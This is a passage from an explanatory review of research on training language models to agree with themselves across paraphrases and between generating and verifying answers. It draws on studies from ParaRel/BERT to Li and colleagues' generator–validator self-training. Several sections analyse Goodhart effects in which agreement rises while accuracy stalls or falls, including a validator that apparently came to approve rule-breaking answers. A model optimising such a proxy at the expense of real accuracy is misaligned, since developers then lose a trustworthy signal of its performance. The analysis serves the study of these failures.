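In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each fact with a new one in every training sentence. The models then generated the new answer and almost never the old one. When asked to verify answers, however, they accepted both, although each question was supposed to have only one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that nothing in the new sentences marked the old answer as wrong, which is how most updates reach a model in practice. For example, articles about a new prime minister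 rarely mention who no longer holds the job.

A simple generator–validator check would miss this contradiction, because the model generates the new answer and then accepts it when asked. The check would need to ask about the old answer too. Verification also loses its usual advantage here, because the validator no longer distinguishes the current answer from the outdated one. Whether a method should change generation to match verification, or the reverse, may depend on how the model learned the fact.

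Davidson and colleagues looked for similar patterns in commercial models, using closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The table gives averages over the three subjects, with the models' reasoning effort set to low.

| Model | Generates the right answer | Accepts the right answer | Rejects a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
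| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

The verification and generation columns are not directly comparable, because guessing works far better on a yes-or-no question than on a basketball score. GPT 5.4's 73% average on verification is 23 points above guessing, whereas almost all of its 45% on generation must be recall. The way the gap varied with coverage is more informative. Models could do neither task for events with little coverage, could verify but often not generate for events with more, and could do both for events with the most. The invented facts had followed the same order.

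GPT 5.4 stayed at 45% on generation when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts a model cannot recall directly, but they compared reasoning with immediate answers. A model at low effort may already have recovered what it can. An exact score or closing price also offers fewer clues to reason from than most facts on Wikipedia.

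The evidence for the multi-verse state in commercial models is weaker. When asked whether a song held a certain chart position in a given week, the models rejected the song that held it a week earlier or later less often than they rejected a random song from the top ten. But neighbouring weeks are easy to confuse. Gemini 3 Flash mixed up later weeks about as often as earlier ones, which ordinary confusion explains better than the survival of outdated facts.

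### Training on the consequences of a fact

If training on a fact does not teach a model what follows from it, one remedy is to write out the consequences and train on those too. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) automated this before Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. The method starts with a seed statement from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts, and estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The method then picks the most probable set of true and false labels that respects all the implications and contradictions, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

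In an invented example, a model gives the seed "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan" a 60% chance of being true. It gives a consequence, "Japan has had no emperor since 1912", 10%, and a contradicting statement, "Emperor Taishō succeeded Meiji", 90%. If the seed is true, the consequence must be true and the contradicting statement false, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006. If the seed is false, the other two statements can take their more likely labels, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The second product is larger, so the method marks the seed as false, even though the model gave the seed alone a 60% chance of being true. The same method could mark a true seed as false if the model were confidently wrong about the other two statements.

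Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version without correct answers can raise accuracy on a question if two conditions hold. The answers to the seed questions must be right with probability at least p, and seeing a correct seed answer must multiply the model's chance of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/p. For example, if seeds are right 80% of the time and the model answers the new question correctly 40% of the time, a correct seed must raise that to at least 50%. Correct seeds then contribute at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and any right answers that follow wrong seeds add to that. The gain depends on the model answering more accurately when a related fact is in its context, as Gemini did in Lampinen and colleagues' tests.

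In experiments with Llama 2 7B, the method raised accuracy in judging claims about people, places and things from 71.7% to 83.5%, even though none of its seeds were trusted. But training on the seeds alone, with no deduction, reached 80.0%, which was not significantly worse. Akyürek and colleagues also tested 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "The actress Zendaya grew up in the US" and "The actress Zendaya grew up in Scotland." In the table, the column for pairs judged both false can be calculated from the other columns, because a pair with two identical labels always has one correct label.

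| Training | Both judged true | Both judged false | Both judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 34.4% | 18.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 28.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Contradictions | 12.0% | 36.8% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| Implications and contradictions | 19.2% | 27.6% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

All three kinds of training made the model more accurate. Compared with training on seeds, training on contradictions cut the share of pairs in which the model judged both claims true from 20.4% to 12.0%, but it did not increase the share judged correctly. Instead, the model rejected both claims more often. Rejecting both is consistent, since Zendaya could have grown up in a third country, but it is no closer to the truth, which makes this a small real-world example of causal Goodhart.

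Deductive Closure Training did more for consequences of new facts. For example, after an update saying that Rishi Sunak is prime minister, a model should name his wife when asked who the prime minister's wife is. With 1,000 invented updates, accuracy on questions of this kind was 4.1% after fine-tuning on the updates alone and 15.4% with the best version of the method. With only ten updates, the corresponding figures were 0.7% and 41.7%, though these rest on few questions. On reversed questions about celebrities' parents, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3%, while accuracy in the trained direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. Gains on reversed descriptions of people were much smaller, from 3.7% to 10.7% in one direction and from 3.0% to 15.7% in the other.

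Some of this improvement may come from training on the statements being tested. Akyürek and colleagues used a general prompt because, as they acknowledge, one designed for reversals could generate all the reversed test examples. But even a general prompt will produce some of them. A model trained on both "A's mother is B" and "B's child is A" can answer both questions without having learned to infer one statement from the other, as in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments.

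Rewarding a model for agreement between its answers differs from training it on facts. Deductive Closure Training first selects which statements to treat as true and then trains on them, so a trusted seed determines which answer has to change. An agreement reward doesn't specify which answer should change. Berglund, Lampinen, Zhang and Davidson and their colleagues also trained models on facts, and none of them rewarded agreement. Their results explain why a model's answers can be inconsistent and give some reason to expect narrow improvements, such as better answers to paraphrased questions but not to reversed ones. Only experiments that use an agreement reward can show how far its effects extend.

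## Paraphrase training in the ParaRel experiment

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They trained BERT to give the same answer to different phrasings of a fact, then tested it on factual relations left out of the training. BERT is much smaller than current models and fills in blanks rather than holding conversations, so its scores are only of historical interest. The design is still useful because the researchers repeated the training with parts removed, which shows what each part contributed.

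### The phrasings and the starting point

Elazar and colleagues first built ParaRel, a collection of 328 phrasings of 38 factual relations. Each phrasing is a template such as "X was born in Y". They took one template per relation from an existing benchmark, added correct paraphrases from a second collection, searched Wikipedia for other wordings and wrote more themselves. When they asked graduate students whether a sample of 156 phrasings meant the same as the original templates, the agreement score was 95.5%.

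They then filled the templates with 26,813 pairs of subjects and objects. Their consistency scores cover the 31 of 38 factual relations in which each subject has only one right object. The other seven include "shares a border with", where a model can name Albania as Greece's neighbor in one answer and Bulgaria in another without contradicting itself. For each relation, the models had to choose from a list of the objects that occur in it, which made agreement easier.

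The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both phrasings in only 61.1% of pairs. It answered correctly 48.1% of the time with the original template, and answered correctly in every phrasing for 29.5% of facts. Its consistency ranged from 92% on the relation "capital of" to 44% on "owned by". Even when two phrasings shared their vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order, it gave different answers about a fifth of the time.

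Accuracy and consistency were closely correlated (presumably across factual relations), with coefficients ranging from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large. BERT-large was also more consistent on facts it got right in at least one phrasing (65.2%) than on the rest (48.1%). This comparison probably understates the link, because the more different answers a model gives for a fact, the more likely it is that one of them is right, which puts the fact in the first group.

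But consistency could also be high without knowledge, as with the baseline that always gives the most common object. In a less artificial case, a small RoBERTa model trained on one million tokens of text was more consistent than a larger one trained on a hundred million (37.1% against 31.5%), although it was only half as accurate (11.2% against 22.1%).

### The two losses

The training minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

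L = λ·L_c + L_MLM

L_c is the consistency loss, L_MLM is the masked-word loss, and λ sets the balance between them. To calculate L_c, take two phrasings of the same question and let P and Q be the probabilities that the model gives to each candidate answer under each phrasing. The pair adds

D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P), where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/Q(a)]

The sum runs over the candidate answers a. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ, so adding both treats the two phrasings equally. L_c sums this total over every pair of phrasings.

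Comparing the model's top answers directly would match the consistency score more closely, but it would be hard to train on. A small change in the parameters usually leaves the top answer unchanged, so the comparison would rarely show which changes help. Probabilities change smoothly, and if they become identical across paraphrases, the top answers match too.

Suppose the model assigns 80% to NBC and 20% to ABC under one phrasing of the *Seinfeld* question, but 40% to NBC and 60% to ABC under another. The pair adds about 0.72 to the loss (using natural logarithms). This amount falls to zero if NBC rises to 80% under the second phrasing, which corrects a wrong answer, or if it drops to 40% under the first, which makes a correct answer wrong.

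The masked-word loss continues BERT's original training, in which the model predicts words hidden from a sentence, and was included to preserve what BERT could already do. Elazar and colleagues tried Wikipedia text for this part but got better results with sentences made from the templates of the training relations. These sentences had to be complete before words could be hidden in them, so they probably contained correct objects. The researchers also used correct answers to pick the best version of the model. Their training therefore used some labels, although none came from the factual relations in the final test.

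### Results on 25 untrained factual relations

The researchers trained the model on three factual relations: a work's original language, what something is named after, and the network that first aired a programme. They used three more to choose among versions of the model and tested on the remaining 25. They avoided training on relations about places because many of the relations concern places, and the overlap could have made transfer look better than it was. The table shows the results for BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT.

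| Model | Consistency | Accuracy | Right in every phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest object | 100% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| BERT-base before this training | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Masked-word loss only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Both, with the consistency loss over the whole vocabulary | 62.0% | 46.5% | 31.1% |
| Consistency loss only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

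Training with both losses raised consistency by 5.8 points and accuracy by 1.8. All the improvements over the original BERT were statistically significant. But training without the consistency loss produced nearly half of the gain in consistency and most of the gain in accuracy. Adding that loss contributed the other 3.1 points of consistency and 0.5 points of accuracy. The researchers tested significance only against the original BERT, so the 0.5-point gain in accuracy may be noise.

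The consistency loss produced a larger gain in the share of facts that BERT got right in every phrasing, which rose from 30.9% to 33.2%. This helps users who can't know which phrasing works best. We would also expect this gain if the training mainly taught BERT to give right answers it already gave for some phrasings in response to others.

### Collapse without the masked-word loss

When the researchers removed the masked-word loss, consistency reached 80.8% and accuracy fell to 16.9%, well below the score for always naming the most common object. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the masked-word loss prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. They don't report which answers this model gave. It didn't always give the same answer, or its consistency would have been 100%. But such high consistency with such low accuracy suggests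 that its answers depended much less on the subject of the question than before.

This could be extremal or causal Goodhart. If it is extremal, consistency and accuracy are correlated within the normal range, and the correlation breaks down only when training pushes consistency above that range. The pretrained models in the main comparison were between 49.8% and 61.1% consistent, so 80.8% is unusual as an average. It is less unusual for a single factual relation, since BERT-large was 92% consistent on "capital of".

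If the causal explanation is right, the link between consistency and accuracy should be weak from the start, because the training acts on agreement and not on knowledge. The milder run with both losses offers some evidence for this. BERT-large was 2.6 points more consistent than BERT-base and 2.3 points more accurate, and the larger RoBERTa beat the smaller one by 4.2 points on both measures. The consistency loss raised consistency by a similar amount, 3.1 points, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points. The link had therefore weakened well inside the normal range, before training went on to produce the extreme score, which makes causal Goodhart the better explanation. Measuring accuracy during training would be a better test. The causal explanation would be favoured if accuracy stayed flat or fell from the first steps, and the extremal one if it rose before it fell.

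In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used essentially the same two-sided KL loss to train MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. They trained it on reworded yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. With that loss alone, the model soon answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image, and its accuracy fell to chance.

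They prevented this by adding a second loss that penalised wrong answers. On 158 test questions, the number of answers that flipped after rewording fell from 23 to 7, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On 250 questions from another hospital dataset, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Neither change in accuracy is large enough to rule out chance. Because the second loss supplied correct answers, these results don't show how training for agreement alone would affect accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a similar combination for models that look up documents, with one reward for agreement across paraphrases and another for correct answers.

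### Two readings of the BERT result

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT became better at being consistent and that this ability generalised. The results on the 25 factual relations it was not trained on are good evidence for some kind of transfer, because memorising matching answers about television networks would not make a model more consistent about, say, who owns a company.

Even so, BERT's knowledge may not have improved. Across all 31 factual relations, the original BERT-base gave the right answer in at least one phrasing for 63.0% of facts, but in the original template for only 45.8%. The trained model's accuracy was 47.4%, well within what it could have reached by choosing better among answers the original model already gave. The researchers did not report how many facts the trained model got right in at least one phrasing, which would have helped to show whether it had gained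 any. They found that the training transferred to new factual relations, but did not test whether it transferred to other relation types, such as negation or implication.

Training on template sentences made BERT more consistent on the 25 other factual relations even without the consistency loss, so part of what transferred may have been familiarity with the test. BERT may have learned to treat short template sentences as requests for a fact. It can't simply have learned to answer with the right kind of word, because the candidate lists already ensured that.

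The training did not help with a further task either. The researchers fine-tuned the more consistent BERT on SQuAD, a reading test in which a passage contains the answer to each question, and tested it on original and paraphrased questions. It did about as well as ordinary BERT on both. This is evidence against the idea that the training taught BERT a general skill of ignoring wording. It is weak evidence about stored facts, because the model could find the answers in the passages.

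The researchers also examined the model's internal state at the blank, just before the model fills it in, and found that these states clustered more by phrasing than by subject. Sentences about different countries in the same words tended to be closer together than sentences about one country in different words. This pattern held even for "capital of", where BERT-large was very consistent, and in all but one model the strength of the clustering had almost no correlation with consistency. The clustering may therefore not mean that the model's knowledge is poorly organised, because the states presumably contain much information about wording that doesn't affect the answer. The researchers analysed only models without consistency training, so the results do not show whether the training reorganised anything inside the model.

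### Newer models and held-out facts

Rewording still changes the answers of much newer models, though less often. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but provoke wrong answers. They tested each model only on factual questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. On a set called SimpleQuestions, GPT-5 got about 10% of these wrong after one paraphrase, and 26% wrong on at least one of five. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40% and 87%. Everyday rewording should cause fewer errors than paraphrases designed to cause them. A language model judged whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and whether the answers were correct. GPT-5 has since had several successors.

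Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrased items from SimpleQuestions. This was ordinary supervised training with no reward for agreement, so it does not repeat the BERT experiment. But they did measure how many facts the model got right in at least one phrasing before and after training, which the BERT experiment did not. They had several models write up to eight test paraphrases of each question. The table gives the results for paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, which had not written the training paraphrases. PopQA is a separate set of factual questions not used in training.

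| Test questions | Average accuracy | Right in every paraphrase | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, before | 21.6% | 5.7% | 42.0% |
| SimpleQuestions, after | 26.3% | 18.3% | 36.0% |
| PopQA, before | 15.9% | 6.1% | 26.5% |
| PopQA, after | 17.9% | 10.6% | 24.5% |

Paraphrases from three other models produced the same pattern. The model answered correctly in every paraphrase for many more facts, its average accuracy rose a little, and it answered correctly in at least one paraphrase for fewer facts. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model became more consistent on questions it could already answer, rather than mainly acquiring new knowledge. The fall in the last column does not necessarily mean that the model lost facts. A model whose answers vary makes up to eight different guesses at each question, and some will be correct by chance.

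This supports the sceptical reading of the BERT result and also shows why the training has some value. After training, someone who asks a PopQA question once is slightly more likely to get a correct answer, even though the training included none of those questions. The benefit is smaller for questions less like the training material. The share of facts answered correctly in every paraphrase rose by 12.6 points on SimpleQuestions but by 4.5 on PopQA.

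Accuracy can also fall while consistency rises. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned three models to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase of it and check that they would choose the same option for both. Choi then tested them on questions not used in training, each in three wordings. The table shows accuracy and the average spread, which is the standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings. A lower spread means more consistency. The spreads are calculated from Choi's score, which is a logarithm of the spread.

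| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: spread | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.22 → 0.16 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.14 → 0.13 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.04 → 0.03 |

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost more than five points of accuracy, while Mistral became more accurate and slightly less consistent. Llama's gains in consistency may be partly an artifact of how Choi selected the questions, keeping only those on which the original Llama did well in some wordings and worse in others. Almost any change to Llama would make it look more consistent on these questions, an effect known as regressional Goodhart.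 The other two models are a fairer test, and their gains were smaller.

### Training without correct answers

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) is the closest modern counterpart to the BERT experiment, and it uses no correct answers in its training losses. It put each example to a model in 4 to 15 wordings and trained the model towards the majority answer, skipping examples with no majority. A further loss pulled the model's predictions on wordings where it was less confident towards its predictions on wordings where it was more confident and had given the majority answer. The paper tested this method on 11 classification datasets, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another or which ending fits a story, not about recalling facts.

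For Qwen2.5-3B, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6 points on average, and the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) rose by 8.9. Training on the majority answer alone did almost as well, with gains of 11.7 and 8.4 points. The researchers also tried an older method that trains the model to match its outputs across pairs of wordings, much as the BERT loss did. It lowered agreement by 0.4 points and raised the F1 score by only 1.4. The majority vote provides a target answer, which the pairwise loss does not, and training toward that answer helps if majorities are usually right.

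On three datasets where the majority answer was unreliable, training increased agreement with little or no improvement in performance. One was WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The original Qwen model did very badly on it, and training raised its agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered its F1 score from 11.5 to 10.0.

When Hejabi and colleagues trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another, performance improved in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement in 64. Learning to pick the right ending for a story can't supply the facts needed for a different test, so the training must have improved something more general, such as how the model reads instructions and options. The model's internal states for different wordings of an example also became slightly more alike on 10 of the 11 datasets. On the four datasets where the researchers could check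 properly, the states for examples with different correct answers stayed at least as far apart as before, so the training had not simply made all the states more alike.

A consistency penalty does not always transfer so well. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), compared several training methods on four Llama and Qwen models. One method penalizes differences in the model's output probabilities between wordings. On new examples of the trained tasks in the trained wordings, this method gave the two Llama models the most similar probabilities of any method, but the advantage disappeared on unseen tasks and wordings. On the Qwen models, it did worse than training with a single wording. Mixing many wordings into the training set, without a consistency penalty, gave the most accurate results in three of the four models.

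Sadrieh suggests one reason why training on many wordings can fail to make answers consistent. Each wording of an example produces its own adjustment to the parameters, and for 57% of parameters, at least two wordings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these adjustments, which cancels about a fifth of their size. Two methods that keep only the adjustments in the majority direction nearly halved the variation between wordings in the two smaller models, with little loss of accuracy.

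Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement about transfer. Hejabi and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of options, and the BERT experiment also used lists of candidates. Sadrieh mainly scored the text the models wrote. When he scored the same models by how they ranked fixed options, the gap between the best and worst wordings shrank, and most methods became indistinguishable on Qwen3-8B. A model can rank the right option first in every wording and still write different answers when it has no list to choose from. Results on newer models therefore support the BERT experiment's finding of moderate gains on new facts, but they give much less support to the claim that an agreement loss teaches a skill that works on any task and in any wording.

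## Fine-tuning on answers the model itself confirms

A model can also check its own answers, and developers can use its verdicts as the training signal. Li and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Alpaca-30B, an open instruction-following model with 30 billion parameters. In June 2023, GPT-4 confirmed its own answers only 76% of the time. Alpaca and the commercial models they compared it with are now outdated, but the experiment still matters because the researchers measured agreement and accuracy separately, on six tasks and after each of three rounds of training.

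### The procedure

One of the tasks is adding and subtracting numbers of up to five digits. A single item goes through these steps:

1. Generate. A prompt asks the model for one correct and one incorrect answer to "What is 89541 - 9374?" The model offers 80167 as correct and 98815 as incorrect.
2. Validate. A new prompt shows the question with one of the two answers, chosen at random, and asks whether the computation is true or false.
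3. Filter. If the model calls 80167 true, or 98815 false, its two responses agree and the researchers keep the pair. Otherwise they discard it.
4. Fine-tune. They train the model on the pairs they kept, maximising log p(y_G | x_G) + log p(y_V | x_V). Here x_G and x_V are the generator and validator prompts, and y_G and y_V are the model's responses to them.
5. Repeat. The fine-tuned model produces a new set of pairs, more of which pass the filter. The researchers then train the original model on the new set, rather than training the fine-tuned one further.

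Nobody supplies the right answer at any step, so if the model had given 80177 as its correct answer and then called it true, the pair would have passed the filter and training would have reinforced the mistake.

Because of the random choice in step 2, a validator that approves everything agrees with the generator only half the time. This precaution is needed because models tend to approve their own work. When models scored their own answers in *Mind the Gap* (2024), every model's most common score was 10, the top mark. In tasks where the validator picks between options A and B, Li and colleagues shuffle the order, so always picking A also scores 50%. Neither precaution stops the validator from approving the generator's unintended mistakes.

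### Agreement and accuracy on six tasks

In the question-answering task, the model gives a correct and a misleading answer to a trivia question, such as what Bruce Willis's real first name is, and then has to pick the correct one. In plan arithmetic, it gets a sum such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and has to change exactly one number on the left to reach a new result, such as changing the 4 to 1 to get 52. In style transfer, it rewrites a text to be, for example, more humorous or formal. In the harmful-questions task, it has to give a harmless reply to a dangerous question. In prompt prioritisation, it has to stick to an assigned persona, so a model playing an advocate of gun control should refuse to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment.

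Average agreement over the six tasks rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. The paper's abstract gives the starting point as 60%, but that figure is for a model that did the two arithmetic tasks without writing out its reasoning, which the trained model was allowed to do. As a control, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on all the pairs, including those that disagreed. Agreement was then only 63.4%, so the gain came from the filter and not from the extra training. They also trained on all the pairs with each labelled as consistent or inconsistent, then asked the model for consistent responses. This raised agreement to 69.1%, well below the result of one round with the filter.

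The table compares the original model with the model after three rounds. Figures in brackets are for unfiltered self-training.

| Task | Agreement | Generator score | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 79.9% → 96.4% (74.8%) | 66.3% → 67.5% (68.4%) | 65.4% → 69.6% (66.5%) |
| Plan arithmetic | 71.2% → 97.0% (71.9%) | 44.1% → 47.5% (43.4%) | 97.0% → 96.3% (97.1%) |
| Style transfer | 75.9% → 93.9% (73.6%) | 89.2% → 88.4% (88.4%) | 75.4% → 85.3% (75.2%) |
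| Prompt prioritisation | 49.0% → 98.0% (44.0%) | 41.8% → 83.7% (40.4%) | 81.7% → 99.6% (82.1%) |
| Harmful questions | 51.6% → 82.8% (53.5%) | 75.4% → 83.7% (75.2%) | 85.7% → 96.7% (91.4%) |
| Arithmetic | 62.9% → 96.5% (62.6%) | 66.8% → 72.7% (69.1%) | 74.3% → 82.9% (74.5%) |

The generator score is the share of correct answers in the arithmetic tasks and the share of exact matches with the reference answer in question answering. GPT-4 graded the responses in the other three tasks. Li and colleagues measured validator accuracy on separate test items with known right answers. Most of the wrong or harmful examples in these items came from another model. This design is useful because a validator can't score well on those items just by agreeing with its own generator's answers.

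On question answering, the task closest to factual knowledge, agreement rose by 16.5 points, but the generator score rose by only 1.2 and validator accuracy by 4.2. Self-training raised the generator score slightly more, though the difference is too small to mean much.

Before training, Alpaca picked the answer it had itself called correct 79.9% of the time, but when it had to choose between a true answer and another model's wrong answer it picked the true one only 65.4% of the time. After training the figures were 96.4% and 69.6%. It had become very good at recognising its own answer and only a little better at recognising the right one. The comparison is rough, since the wrong answers came from different models. But if the agreement and generator scores apply to the same questions, Alpaca now stood by an answer marked wrong on at least 32.5 − 3.6 = 28.9% of them, whereas before training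 the minimum was 13.6%. (In some of these cases neither of its two answers was right, so it had no good option.)

The result also depended on the form of the check. When the validator had to judge a single answer true or false instead of choosing between two, training raised agreement only from 51.3% to 54.5%, barely above chance. Li and colleagues describe the trends in the two designs as similar. That description fits accuracy but not agreement, since in both designs the validator's accuracy rose by about four points and the generator's hardly changed.

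### A gain that disappeared in plan arithmetic

In plan arithmetic, the first round worked very well, but the third undid most of the benefit. The bottom row of the table below, calculated from the two rows above it, shows the expected agreement if the validator were as accurate on the generator's answers as on the test items, and if the generator always gave a wrong answer when asked for one.

| Plan arithmetic | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
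|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured agreement | 71.2% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Generator accuracy | 44.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Validator accuracy | 97.0% | 96.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Expected agreement | 71% | 79% | 78% | 72% |

Before training, the expected and measured figures matched. Agreement was low because the validator was nearly always right and the generator was often wrong. After round 3, the generator was wrong more than half the time and the validator was still right on 96% of the test items, so agreement should have fallen back to about 72%, but it was 97%. The validator must have been approving many answers that counted as wrong.

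The wording of the prompts suggests how this could happen. The generator has to change exactly one number, but the validator is shown only the finished sum and asked whether it is correct. An answer such as 4×4 + 3×12 = 52 is true but breaks the rule, because it changes two numbers. The validator would correctly accept it, the pair would pass the filter, and the next round would train the generator to break the rule again. This is a guess, because the published scores don't show which mistakes the generator made. The validator may also have come to accept its own generator's false sums while still rejecting another model's. Either way, agreement between the generator and the validator no longer indicated whether the generator had solved the problem, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

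Between rounds 2 and 3, generator accuracy fell by 15 points while agreement rose by 0.1 points, so a developer without correct answers to check against would not have noticed the drop.

### Gains that lasted

On three tasks both the generator and the validator were clearly better after three rounds than before, and better than after self-training.

The largest gains were in prompt prioritisation, where the generator score doubled from 41.8% to 83.7% and validator accuracy rose from 81.7% to 99.6%. Self-training changed neither by more than about a point. The task may favour this method because the right response to a conflicting request is a refusal that names the persona, which makes it easy for the validator to tell who is speaking. A filter that keeps responses the validator can identify will therefore tend to keep these refusals. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often refused in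 this way, and its agreement on the task was 79.6%, against 52.0% for GPT-4. Alpaca probably learned a better policy here rather than any new fact, but its behaviour did improve.

On harmful questions, the share of acceptable replies rose from 75.4% to 83.7%, after a peak of 87.3% in round 2. With self-training, it ended at 75.2%. Validator accuracy rose from 85.7% to 96.7%, and self-training produced about half of that gain. The validator's improvement is hard to attribute to a bias toward its own replies, because the test replies came from another model and the correct verdict was the majority view of three human raters. Agreement ended at 82.8%, the lowest of the six tasks, so accuracy can improve solidly without near-perfect agreement.

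Arithmetic gives the best evidence that the model got better at finding right answers, because refusing or changing tone can't make a wrong answer correct. The generator's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.5%, 71.7% and 72.7% over three rounds, while self-training reached 69.1%. The validator's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 86.9% in round 1, then fell to 82.9%. The model may not have learned anything new about numbers, but it applied what it knew to new problems more reliably.

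Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 14% for the generator and, in round 3, 8.5% for the validator. The generator's average gain over the six tasks was 12.4 points after round 1, 13.6 after round 2 and 10.0 after round 3, so the model with 94.1% agreement did not give the best answers. One task, prompt prioritisation, accounts for 70% of the generator's gain in round 3. The average gain over the other five tasks was 3.6 points.

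### New questions, styles and topics

Li and colleagues then tested agreement on material left out of the training. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. For style transfer, they trained on 40 styles and tested on 12 others. For harmful questions, they trained on five topics, including race and law, and tested on five others, including the environment and psychology.

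| Test material | Original model | Self-training | Filtered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.4% | 68.3% | 86.1% |
| Unseen styles | 65.9% | 70.3% | 87.1% |
| Unseen harm topics | 75.3% | 75.7% | 89.9% |

Agreement clearly transferred to questions the model had never seen, so the model can't have memorised matching responses to them. Self-training produced little or none of the gain. However, some of the unseen styles, such as "humorous", "lighthearted" and "positive", were close to training styles such as "witty", "playful" and "optimistic".

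All the figures in this table measure agreement. In the appendix, the researchers explain how they built the three test sets but report no accuracy for them, so these results don't show whether the model answered Natural Questions any better. The TriviaQA results give little reason to expect that it did, since agreement there rose by a similar amount but the generator score hardly moved.

The style validator provides some evidence that accuracy gains can also transfer to text from a different source. Its training data were sentences that Alpaca had written and restyled, but its accuracy test used positive and negative versions of restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. Accuracy on these reviews rose from 75.4% to 85.3%, while self-training produced no gain. All these tests still concern the one relation type the model was trained on. Li and colleagues did not test whether a model that confirms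 its own answers also handles paraphrases or negations better.

### Agreement as a filter for better data

Li and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy to better training data, because the answers that pass the filter are right more often than the ones it removes. If one side is much stronger, the surviving pairs mostly reflect its judgement and only the weaker side improves, but both can improve if they are good at different things.

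The arithmetic data fit the first part of this well. In the pairs Alpaca-30B produced, 66% of the generator's answers were right before filtering and 83% after. This is about what we would expect if the generator and validator made mistakes independently. Of 100 answers offered as correct, 66 are right and 34 wrong. A validator that is right 72% of the time, as Alpaca's was on this data, approves 0.72 × 66 ≈ 47.5 of the right answers and 0.28 × 34 ≈ 9.5 of the wrong ones, so about 83% of the 57 approved answers are right. The match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows why a mediocre validator can still be a useful filter, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the generator.

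In question answering, filtering raised the generator's average score on the data (measured by word overlap with the reference answer) only from 0.39 to 0.41. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues reported that answers with agreement scored 10% higher on exact match than answers without it. Even with that gap, if about 80% of answers pass the filter, removing the other 20% raises the average by only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. A filter that removes so few answers can't improve the data much, and the generator did not improve.

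The same reasoning suggests that the method should become less effective over repeated rounds, because nearly every pair passes once the model has learned to agree with itself. After round 3 in arithmetic, only 3.5% of pairs disagreed. Half the checks concern answers offered as correct, so the validator rejected at most 7% of those answers. Since 72.7% of them were right, at most 72.7 / 93 ≈ 78% of the approved answers could have been right, compared with 83% in the first round's data. The model's approval had therefore become a weaker sign that an answer was correct, even though the model itself was more accurate.

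The claim that the weaker side learns from the stronger also has some support. In plan arithmetic, the validator started out excellent and the generator poor, and the generator gained 19 points in the first round. In style transfer, the generator was already good and only the validator improved. But the claim doesn't explain why the plan-arithmetic generator then got worse, even though the validator did as well as before on the test items.

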